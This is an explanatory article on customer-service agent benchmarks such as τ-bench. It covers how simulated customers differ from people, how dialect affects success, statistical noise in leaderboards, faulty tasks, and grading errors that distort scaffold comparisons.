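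Realistic audio lowered some agents' scores more than others. On the retail tasks, adding accents alone lowered xAI's score from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell by one point. The accents came from synthetic voices, so results with real speakers could differ. Many calls failed at the identity check, where agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out.

Ray and colleagues also looked at whether the simulated caller was to blame. Two raters found the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. The calls came from two groups of tasks:

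- Two text models had solved the tasks in one group, but most voice agents failed them even with clean audio. The agent made the critical error in 34 of the 43 failed calls, or 79%.
- Most voice agents had solved the tasks in the other group with clean audio but failed them with realistic audio. The agent was responsible for 43 of 48 failures, or 90%.

These percentages don't apply to voice failures in general. The sample includes only tasks that agents had already solved with a simulated user under easier conditions, so it excludes tasks that always fail because of the simulated user's errors. The agent's share of all failures may be lower.

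### Which domains still separate the models

Leading models now score almost the same on the telecom tasks. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* listed JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1%, equivalent to failing one task in 114, and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. Removing the user could therefore raise these models' scores by at most 1.2 points, compared with 18 and 25 points for the 2025 models. Critical user errors must also have been far rarer in these runs than the 6% found in the original audit.

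Scores on the retail tasks are also approaching the maximum. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first with 91.9%, although the site has not verified any of the results it lists. The airline tasks leave more room for improvement. On the 26 without known faults, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3%, a difference of about five tasks.

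Banking is the hardest of the text domains. The best score rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May, which ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) attributes to GPT-5.5. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The test can still distinguish strong models from weaker ones, but not these three from each other, because first and third place differ by less than one task in 97.

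Better agents account for only part of the rise since March. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a newer version of the banking tasks, whose grader no longer wrongly fails some agents that recover from a problem. Artificial Analysis also doesn't name the user model beside its telecom and banking scores. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.2, and a different user model could raise or lower the same agent's score.

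Running the older domains is cheap. With gpt-4.1 on both sides, Barres and colleagues paid 8.6 cents per task for the agent and 5.9 cents for the simulated user, or about $40 for one run of all 279 tasks. An episode of τ-bench cost 61 cents in 2024. On Artificial Analysis' telecom and banking pages, the cheapest models now cost $0.00 per task after rounding. Testers can therefore afford to run each task many times, but it is still slow for people to read the conversations and check for errors by the simulated user.

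## Replacing the simulated customer with real people

τ-bench scores come from conversations with a simulated customer, so on their own they can't establish how well an agent would serve people. Two studies in 2026 kept the benchmark's tasks and grading but hired people to play the customer. In January, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared participants who speak different kinds of English. In March, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared people with 31 user models.

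| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| People | About 40 in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth, from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451 in the US |
| Conversations with people | Four per person | 495 (three per task) |
| User models compared with people | GPT-4o | 31, including GPT-4o |

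The participants in both studies played customers, reading a set of instructions and typing their own messages to the agent. Unlike real customers, they had to remember a script, and some of the scripts are hard to keep in mind. In one retail task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and has just placed an order for more than $1,160. The participant has to ask whether the agent can split the payment. If not, they ask whether they can cancel the most expensive item, then whether switching everything to the cheapest options would bring the total down to $1,131, and finally whether they can cancel the order.

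### How calibration error works

To get tasks of varying difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then sorted the tasks into six bins by success rate, from 0% to 100%. They took three tasks from each bin and gave each participant two of the harder tasks and two of the easier ones.

Calibration error is the weighted average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people:

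calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ is the success rate with people in bin *i*, *s*ᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and *w*ᵢ is the bin's share of the conversations with people. For US participants, the gap was largest in two bins:

- In the 0% bin, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people, a gap of 30.8 points.
- In the 60% bin, it succeeded in 39.0%, a gap of 21.0 points.

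Weighted equally, these two bins have a calibration error of (30.8 + 21.0) / 2 = 25.9. The error across all six bins was 15.1, so the other four gaps must average about 10 points.

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an underestimate in one bin can't cancel an overestimate in another. The average success rates were much closer than the calibration error suggests, at 45.2% with US participants and 50% in simulation (the average of the six bins). For these 18 tasks, simulation predicted the overall success rate fairly well, but it was a poor guide to which tasks would be hard for the agent.

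Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people do every task, and the calibration error between the groups was 8.1 points, so an error of zero is not a realistic target either.

### Could the choice of tasks create the gap?

The study used the same simulated runs to sort the tasks into bins and to calculate the simulated success rates, so some of the gap on hard tasks is an artefact. Suppose the agent's true success rate on a task in simulation is 20%. The chance that it fails all of the first five runs is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The task would then go into the 0% bin, and if the agent also succeeded in 20% of conversations with people, the study would record a gap of 20 points where none exists.

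The size of this effect depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks are truly close to impossible for the agent. If every true success rate from 0% to 100% is equally common, a task that the agent completes in *c* of five runs has an expected success rate of (*c* + 1) / 7, which is 14.3% for tasks in the 0% bin. The gap with people then shrinks from 30.8 to 16.5 points, so selection could explain nearly half of it. The original τ-bench results for gpt-4o suggest that more tasks lie at the extremes than this assumes, but a curve fitted to its average score and pass^8 gives a similar expected rate of about 13%.

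For chance to explain the whole gap, the three tasks in the bin would need an average true success rate of 30.8% in simulation. At that rate, the agent has a 16% chance of failing a task five times in a row. This could easily happen with one task, but the bin probably also contains some that the agent fails almost every time. Simulation therefore probably underestimates success on the hardest tasks, though by much less than 31 points.

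Selection matters less in the middle of the scale. For the 60% bin, the same formula gives an expected rate of 57%, and the gap shrinks only from 21.0 to 18.1 points. The evidence that simulation overestimates success is therefore stronger for moderate tasks, although it comes from only three of them. In the 100% bin, the expected rate is 86%, so selection could explain part of the apparent overestimate on the easiest tasks.

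The bins are unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks five more times, 11 tasks changed bins. They conclude that estimates of difficulty are sensitive to the prompt, but if all true success rates are equally common, about 11 tasks would be expected to change bins with the original prompt too.

Choosing the tasks with one set of simulated runs and comparing people with a fresh set would have avoided the problem. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided it by sorting tasks into five bins based on the agent's average success with all 31 user models, so no single model's lucky or unlucky runs could have much effect on a task's bin.

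### Dialects, ages and countries

Seshadri and colleagues recruited White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

| Age of US participants | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, AAVE |
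|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The agent did worse with AAVE speakers in every age group, and the gap grew from 8 points in the youngest to 19 in the oldest. The researchers tested the difference with generalised estimating equations, a form of regression that accounts for each person contributing four conversations. They adjusted for age, education, experience with AI, use of AI and task difficulty. The coefficient for dialect was 0.61 (p < 0.001), which means the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. In separate models by age, the coefficient was 0.67 (p = 0.01) for people aged 35 to 54 and 1.24 (p = 0.001) for those aged 55 and over. The last coefficient means the odds were about 3.5 times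 as high, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people.

Outside the US, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations with Indian participants, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans. The calibration error was 18.9 for India, 17.6 for Nigeria and 15.6 for Kenya. The differences in success rates between countries were not statistically significant (p > 0.49 in every case).

The gap between the two US groups is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Every Standard American English speaker in the analysis was White and every AAVE speaker was Black, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The agent called the right tool with the wrong values in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with Standard American English speakers. The agent may have misread what the AAVE speakers wrote, or more of them may have given it the wrong details.

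The significance tests cover success rates but not calibration errors, which are less certain for small groups. A group of 40 people would have a calibration error of roughly 4 or 5 points by chance even if the agent's true success rates with people matched the simulated ones in every bin. The paper says simulated users represent AAVE and Indian English speakers worst. The evidence is fairly strong for AAVE speakers, whose calibration error was higher in all three age groups, but weaker for Indian participants, whose error was only 1.3 points above the Nigerian figure and 3.3 above the Kenyan one.

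### How people write to an agent

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite. In the January study, words such as "please", "thank you" and "sorry" appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customer's messages and 19.9% of real people's. The simulated customer also asked questions in 18.8% of its messages, compared with 9.8% for real people.

Zhou and colleagues measured more kinds of behaviour. Some of the largest differences were these:

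| Measure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o 1.0% |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | GPT-4o 49.0% |
| Identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses | 2.6 | UserLM-8B 4.8 |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o 14.6%, UserLM-8B 3.0% |
| Messages that change approach, such as "let's try…" | 8.4% | GPT-4o 19.1%, CoSER-8B 16.5% |

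In one retail task, the agent asks for the customer's name and postcode. The person playing the customer types "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, writes a full sentence and adds that it doesn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finishes in three turns and the person in eight.

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated messages averaged 13.4 words, similar to the human average of about 11 to 15 words, depending on the group. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as too wordy. Both can be right, because people mix very short replies with longer ones, and the average doesn't show the short ones. An agent tested only with GPT-4o as the simulated customer would almost never receive replies such as "wrong reservation".

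A person sent exactly that reply, twice, in an airline task where the agent had opened the wrong booking. GPT-4o did something similar in the same task. When the agent pointed out that a booking did not match the trip, GPT-4o apologised and said it did not know which booking was right, but still told the agent to add three bags to the mismatched one. Such cooperation doesn't always help the agent, since it can lead to a wrong change in the database.

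The counts of reactions to errors are approximate because the researchers counted accusatory words, emotional words and changes of approach in all the customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

### Why the agent did worse with people

In the March study, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing users, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" because they give all the information at once, go along with the agent's mistakes and never get frustrated. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with each of the four models built to imitate people or users than with people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following instructions, not to realism.

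Mistakes by the people are another possible explanation. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The simulated customer was at least partly responsible for 42% of its failed conversations, close to the 46% estimated earlier from the audit of τ²-bench's retail tasks. People were at least partly responsible for 73% of theirs. The researchers mention ambiguity, misunderstandings and participants who followed only part of the instructions.

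Participants can be ambiguous or misunderstand the agent, as real customers can, but they can also overlook a preference in their script. If the script says to keep the kettle and return only the lamp, and the participant asks to return both, the agent fails even if it does what the participant asked. A real customer who asked to return both would presumably want to. The 63.6% may therefore be lower than the agent's success rate with real customers.

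Other features of the March study may have raised it. The participants had no money at stake and no real reason to give up in frustration. GPT-5 rated how well each participant had played the role and answered the survey, and the researchers kept only the conversations it passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable, so the filter may have removed some ordinary human confusion along with careless work. The participants could also see traces of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which τ-bench hides from its simulated customer. These effects work in different directions, and the study can't show which is largest.

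The evidence supports the claim that agents usually do better with general-purpose user models than with people role-playing from the same instructions, which is narrower than the claim that simulated users are "easy mode". Some of the advantage comes from how reliably the models follow a script, which real customers don't have.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a score from 0 to 100 called the User-Sim Index. It is the simple average of six parts:

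- **Communication style**, such as politeness and message length.
- **Information**, including how many identifiers the customer gives and how early.
- **Clarification**, including questions, pushback and expressions of uncertainty.
- **Reaction to errors**, including emotion, accusations and changes of approach.
- **Task outcomes**, which is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points.
- **Survey ratings**, which measures how closely a user model's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers about the same conversations.

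The first four parts compare a user model's average behaviour, *M*, with people's average behaviour, *H*. The score for each measure is 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*), so identical values score 100. For short messages, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 6.7. For politeness, where the gap is smaller relative to the total, it scores 47.6. The score for each part is the average of its measures' scores.

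| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Survey ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 33.9 | 62.1 |
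| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, but it was still well below the human score. The largest gap was in style, where no model scored above 60.8. Information was the most human-like of the four kinds of behaviour for 21 of the models, so although models do tend to reveal too much at once, this is not where they differ most from people.

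The index can mislead a tester who only wants to predict success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error, equal to the error between groups of people, while GPT-3.5-turbo had by far the highest. Yet GPT-3.5-turbo has the higher index, because its style and reactions to errors are closer to people's. An agent can succeed on about the same share of tasks with a simulated customer as with people, even if the simulated customer writes very differently. The researchers recommend reporting the index's parts separately.

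The table also shows that the two studies disagree less about GPT-4o than they appear to. Its calibration error was 15.1 in January and 9.6 in March, but the studies used different agents, tasks, bins and participants, and the selection effect inflates only the January figure. About half of the US participants in January spoke AAVE, whereas 12% of the March participants were Black and 66% were White. For speakers of Standard American English alone, the January figure was 11.7.

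### When the customer and the grader disagree

After each conversation in the March study, participants judged whether the agent had completed the task. Their judgements were almost unrelated to τ-bench's automatic grade. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench graded as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it graded as passes. Since 63.6% of the conversations passed, these figures imply that participants and τ-bench agreed only about 53% of the time.

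Some of this disagreement comes from correct refusals, which the grader counts as successes but a customer who leaves without a refund may not. The survey had a separate answer for tasks the agent could not complete because of the shop's or airline's policy, and the grader passed 81% of the conversations with that answer.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a pass/fail grade misses much of what matters to customers. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for passed and failed conversations. However, a customer can't see the company's database, and may be happy with an agent that has charged the wrong card. The grader can also be wrong, because the study used the original version of τ-bench, which has known faults. Without an independent check of each disputed conversation, we can't tell how much of the 70.6% comes from the grader's mistakes and how much from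 the customers'.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found a similar pattern with people who only read the conversations. Three raters scored 150 transcripts from τ²-bench without knowing the outcomes. The agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfactory (57.5%), almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). The raters' satisfaction therefore didn't predict whether the agent had completed the task, so a company that cares about both needs to measure them separately.

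User models are not a good substitute for people's ratings either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants did by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the task was complete.

### Trying to fix the simulated customer with a prompt

The obvious remedy is to tell the user model to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 25 airline and 25 retail tasks. Their new prompt told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration when the agent made mistakes.

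| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that contain a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
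| Calibration error | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer's politeness and timing of information moved closer to the human figures, but it now expressed more uncertainty than people did. It also showed less emotion than before, although the prompt had asked for frustration. Overall, it became less like a person, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from those with real people. The test used one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might still work. The result suggests that listing human habits in a prompt is not enough, because a model can exaggerate some of them and ignore others.

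In the January study, prompting the simulated customer to be less polite lowered calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. In another test, Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical name and home city from each country. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. They sorted the tasks into new bins each time, again using only five runs, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Given these mixed results, testers have little reason to think that telling a user model it is Ramesh from Mumbai will make it behave like Indian customers.

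### Whether agents keep their rank

Simulated customers can be useful for comparing agents even if they are unrealistic. If every agent scored ten points higher with simulated customers than with people, the ranking would be the same. It could change only if some agents benefited more than others, for example because they handle three-word replies badly and simulated customers rarely send them.

Neither study tests whether agents keep the same ranking when real people replace the simulated customers. People talked only to GPT-4o in January and only to GPT-5.2 in March. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but with five simulated customers and no real people. They found that the order of the user models on the User-Sim Index stayed roughly the same, but this doesn't show whether the order of the agents would.

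They still see a role for simulated customers, which are fast and repeatable and can cover many models. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The benchmark's developers can then report whether the ranking holds. This is a sensible division of work, especially since changing the user model alone shifted GPT-4o's score by up to 9 points in the January study.

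Evidence from simulation alone suggests that large differences between agents are fairly robust. Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 agent configurations on τ²-bench and had a language model judge the conversations. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by task success, and at 0.93 when a different model simulated the customer. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for agents further apart. This matters because developers often need to choose between agents that are nearly equal. Both rankings also came from conversations with simulated customers, so the high correlation doesn't show that conversations with real customers would produce the same order.

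*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It compares two versions of the same model, one of which was trained on conversations with more varied simulated customers. That version did better both in simulated tests with difficult customers and in live chats with people, where it succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the other version. The people were again role-playing, although the interface revealed the customer's details gradually so that they wouldn't recite them all at once. With 36 people and 239 chats, the difference of 6.9 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the live results are consistent with the simulated ranking but don't firmly establish it.

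## Leaderboards: why the same test gives different scores

Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores. Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests hosted in the UK government's code repository, reports a score of 58.0% for GPT-5 on τ²-bench's airline tasks and quotes a score of 62.5% from the official leaderboard. The Inspect Evals score comes from one run of each task with no message limit, while the leaderboard score averages four runs with a limit of 100 messages. Those differences may have affected the scores, but with only 50 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4.5 points.

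### How much of a score is chance

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample of all the tasks its creators could have written. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on all those possible tasks. If an agent attempts each task once and either passes or fails, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. An agent that passes half of 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%.

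Some of this error comes from which tasks are in the sample, and the rest from differences between runs of the same task. If *V* is the variance of the tasks' true success rates, *R* the average variance between runs of one task and *K* the number of runs per task, the standard error is √((*V* + *R*/*K*)/*n*). Repeated runs therefore reduce only the second part. In Miller's worked example, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally common, so *V* is 1/12 and *R* is 1/6. For 50 tasks, that gives:

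| Runs per task | Standard error for a claim about similar tasks | Standard error for a claim about these 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 5.8 points |
| 4 | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 16 | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| No limit | 4.1 points | 0 points |

The right-hand column applies if a developer only wants to know whether a new prompt helps on these particular tasks. To claim that an agent is good at airline customer service, the developer needs the middle column. Treating four runs of 50 tasks as 200 separate tasks is a common mistake that gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 5.0.

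Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores more stable. Suppose that at temperature 0 a model always gives whichever answer it used to give more often, so it gets each true/false question either always right or always wrong. *R* falls to zero, and every run gives the same score. But *V* rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the standard error for similar questions is still 7.1 points with 50 questions, and repeated runs no longer reduce it.

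Results still vary at temperature 0, as the split-instruction experiments showed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which has no simulated user. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points in some configurations at temperature 0. With the same variation per task, a 50-task test would have a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the coding data imply that it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point.

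Comparing two agents is harder than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. If each agent passes about half of 50 tasks in a single run, a simple comparison needs a gap of about 20 points to be statistically significant. A paired comparison subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test. For the difference to be significant, they must be 11 points apart in a simple comparison, but only 2 to 4 points apart when the tester pairs the results and averages many attempts. Pairing requires the results for every task, which many leaderboards don't show. It also can't remove variation caused by a simulated user, since each agent has its own conversation.

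Small gaps on published leaderboards therefore deserve little weight. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard with one run per row, had 26 rows when its maintainers paused updates. The first and thirteenth rows scored 56% and 44%, a difference of six tasks. Research papers have the same problem. *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for training small models from larger ones. On τ²-bench, the method beat the best alternative by roughly one to two points in five of six set-ups. The paper's main table gives standard deviations over 16 runs for the coding tests, but none for τ²-bench. Five wins out of six are better evidence than any single gain, although the set-ups use the same tasks and some of the same models.

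Even published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Miller's formula accounts for the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but not for the effect of using a different prompt, grader or user model.

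### Changing only the customer

Seshadri and colleagues measured the effect of the user model by keeping GPT-4o as the agent and running all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks three times with each of four simulated customers.

| User model | GPT-4o's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
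| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The 8.9-point gap between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But it is the largest gap among four user models, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have played the customer more competently. It may also have seen the tasks in training, in which case it could have steered the agent towards the expected result. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

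Published scores come from many different simulated customers, including GPT-4 in the original τ-bench, gpt-4.1 in τ²-bench and GPT-5.2 in the banking tasks. EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a guide to running the test, specifies the version of gpt-4.1 dated 14 April 2025 for matching the official leaderboard. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Mandarin and four Southeast Asian languages, uses Qwen3-235B as the customer. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) compared several models for its Japanese version and chose GLM-5.2 because it distorted the results least.

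When a company retires a user model, nobody can test a new agent under the old conditions. Seshadri and colleagues had considered Claude Sonnet 3.5 for their study, but Anthropic retired it in October 2025. Testers can still regrade saved conversations that used a retired model, but they can't start new ones. They can reduce this risk by choosing models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3-235B and GLM-5.2, and keeping a copy. With other models, a leaderboard's maintainers could run several agents with both the old and new user models before the old one is retired. One agent wouldn't be enough, because a change that adds nine points to GPT-4o's score may add two to another agent's.

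### Which episodes count

A benchmark can reasonably leave runs out of the average when they fail for technical reasons, such as a server that stops responding. But Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench's code also classed an agent's empty replies and badly formed tool calls as technical errors. It retried these runs up to three times and excluded any that kept failing. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that often produced such errors, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, the highest of the eleven models compared. When the researchers counted its errors as failures, it scored 28.7%, the lowest. Its telecom score fell from 98.7% to 52.0%. Most of the strongest models' scores changed by only a few points.

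The Japanese version counts an agent's errors as failures and discards a run if the user model caused the error. This avoids blaming the agent for the user model's errors, but it also changes the denominator. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 episodes and the user model breaks down in 10 of the others. The agent's score is 60 out of 90, or 66.7%. If breakdowns are most common in long conversations, the remaining 90 episodes are also easier than the original 100. Rerunning the discarded episodes would help, unless the user model keeps failing on the same tasks.

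Extending this rule to episodes where the user model works but plays its part badly could inflate scores. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, 279 of the 342 Japanese retail runs passed. A grading model attributed 36 of the 63 failures to the simulated customer, and excluding those 36 would raise the score from 81.6% to 91.2%. But the grading model reviewed only failed runs, and excluding only failures can never lower a score. Any runs that passed because the simulated customer revealed too much would still count.

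### Faulty tasks and the agent that does nothing

Yano and colleagues also repaired tasks that were already invalid in English, 6 of 50 in the airline domain and 12 of 114 in retail. In one, the customer wanted a journey of at most three hours including stopovers, but the expected booking took seven and a half. In others, the customer's instructions didn't say which card to use, so an agent passed only if it happened to pick the one in the answer key.

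The repairs mainly helped strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of runs on the six faulty airline tasks in English and 77.8% on the repaired versions in Japanese. The change of language can't explain the rise, because its score on the unmodified airline tasks fell from 95.1% in English to 85.4% in Japanese. The smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 33.3% on the faulty tasks to 11.1% on the repaired ones. With six tasks and three runs each, these figures are rough, but they suggest that faulty tasks make strong and weak agents look more alike. The researchers looked for faults mainly in tasks that GLM-5.2 failed at least twice in three runs, so faults that affect only other models may remain.

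Removing faulty tasks is simpler than repairing them, but it makes the test smaller. Princeton HAL removes the 24 faulty tasks from the original airline benchmark. Some of their answer keys require cancelling flights that the policy doesn't allow to be cancelled, and some tasks require actions on dates that have passed. The highest accuracy on the leaderboard is 58.8% with all 50 tasks and 83.1% with the remaining 26. Removing the tasks also raises the standard error for one run at 50% success from 7.1 to 9.8 percentage points.

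A different fault rewards an agent for doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Many of the customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A good agent refuses and leaves the database as it was. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes those tasks too.

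Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without the skill the task is meant to test. They distinguish it from a failure of outcome validity, where the grader misjudges whether the task is done. Publishing the do-nothing score beside the others would at least show readers how much of a low score an agent could get by doing nothing. A stricter test could also require the agent to look up the reservation and tell the customer why it is refusing. Testers have treated empty responses as successes on impossible tasks, as grounds for dropping a run, and as failures.

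### An agent graded half the time

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton, runs agents on several benchmarks with shared code, partly to avoid bugs in separate implementations. In November 2026, Liu showed that a large gap in scores between two of HAL's scaffolds came from the grading. Liu used only published records and didn't rerun any agents.

HAL had run nine models on the τ-bench airline tasks with both scaffolds. One, called Tool-Calling, was written for this benchmark, and the other, called Generalist, works across many. Liu compared them on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist was 13 points behind overall and trailed with eight of the nine models, which made general-purpose agents look much worse at customer service. The gap arose as follows:

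1. τ-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague or the simulated customer sends a stop signal.
2. The Generalist often finished by sending one closing message and exiting. The customer usually replied without a stop signal, so the episode never formally ended.
3. HAL stored these ungraded episodes as failures. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.
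4. Liu replayed the agents' saved tool calls on a copy of the database and applied the benchmark's own grading rule to the missing episodes.
5. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, level with Tool-Calling, whose own score barely moved.

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
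| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Most of the gain came from tasks where the reference solution only reads the database. An agent passes these if it changes nothing, so they share the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found. Tool-Calling had already received credit under the same rule, so the new comparison is fairer even if both scores are too high. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 newly passed episodes on these tasks, the agent had made the required change itself.

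The correction changed which scaffold scored higher for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Generalist still scored lower for seven of the nine models. With one or two runs per model, gaps of a few points are not meaningful, but the overall shift is well supported.

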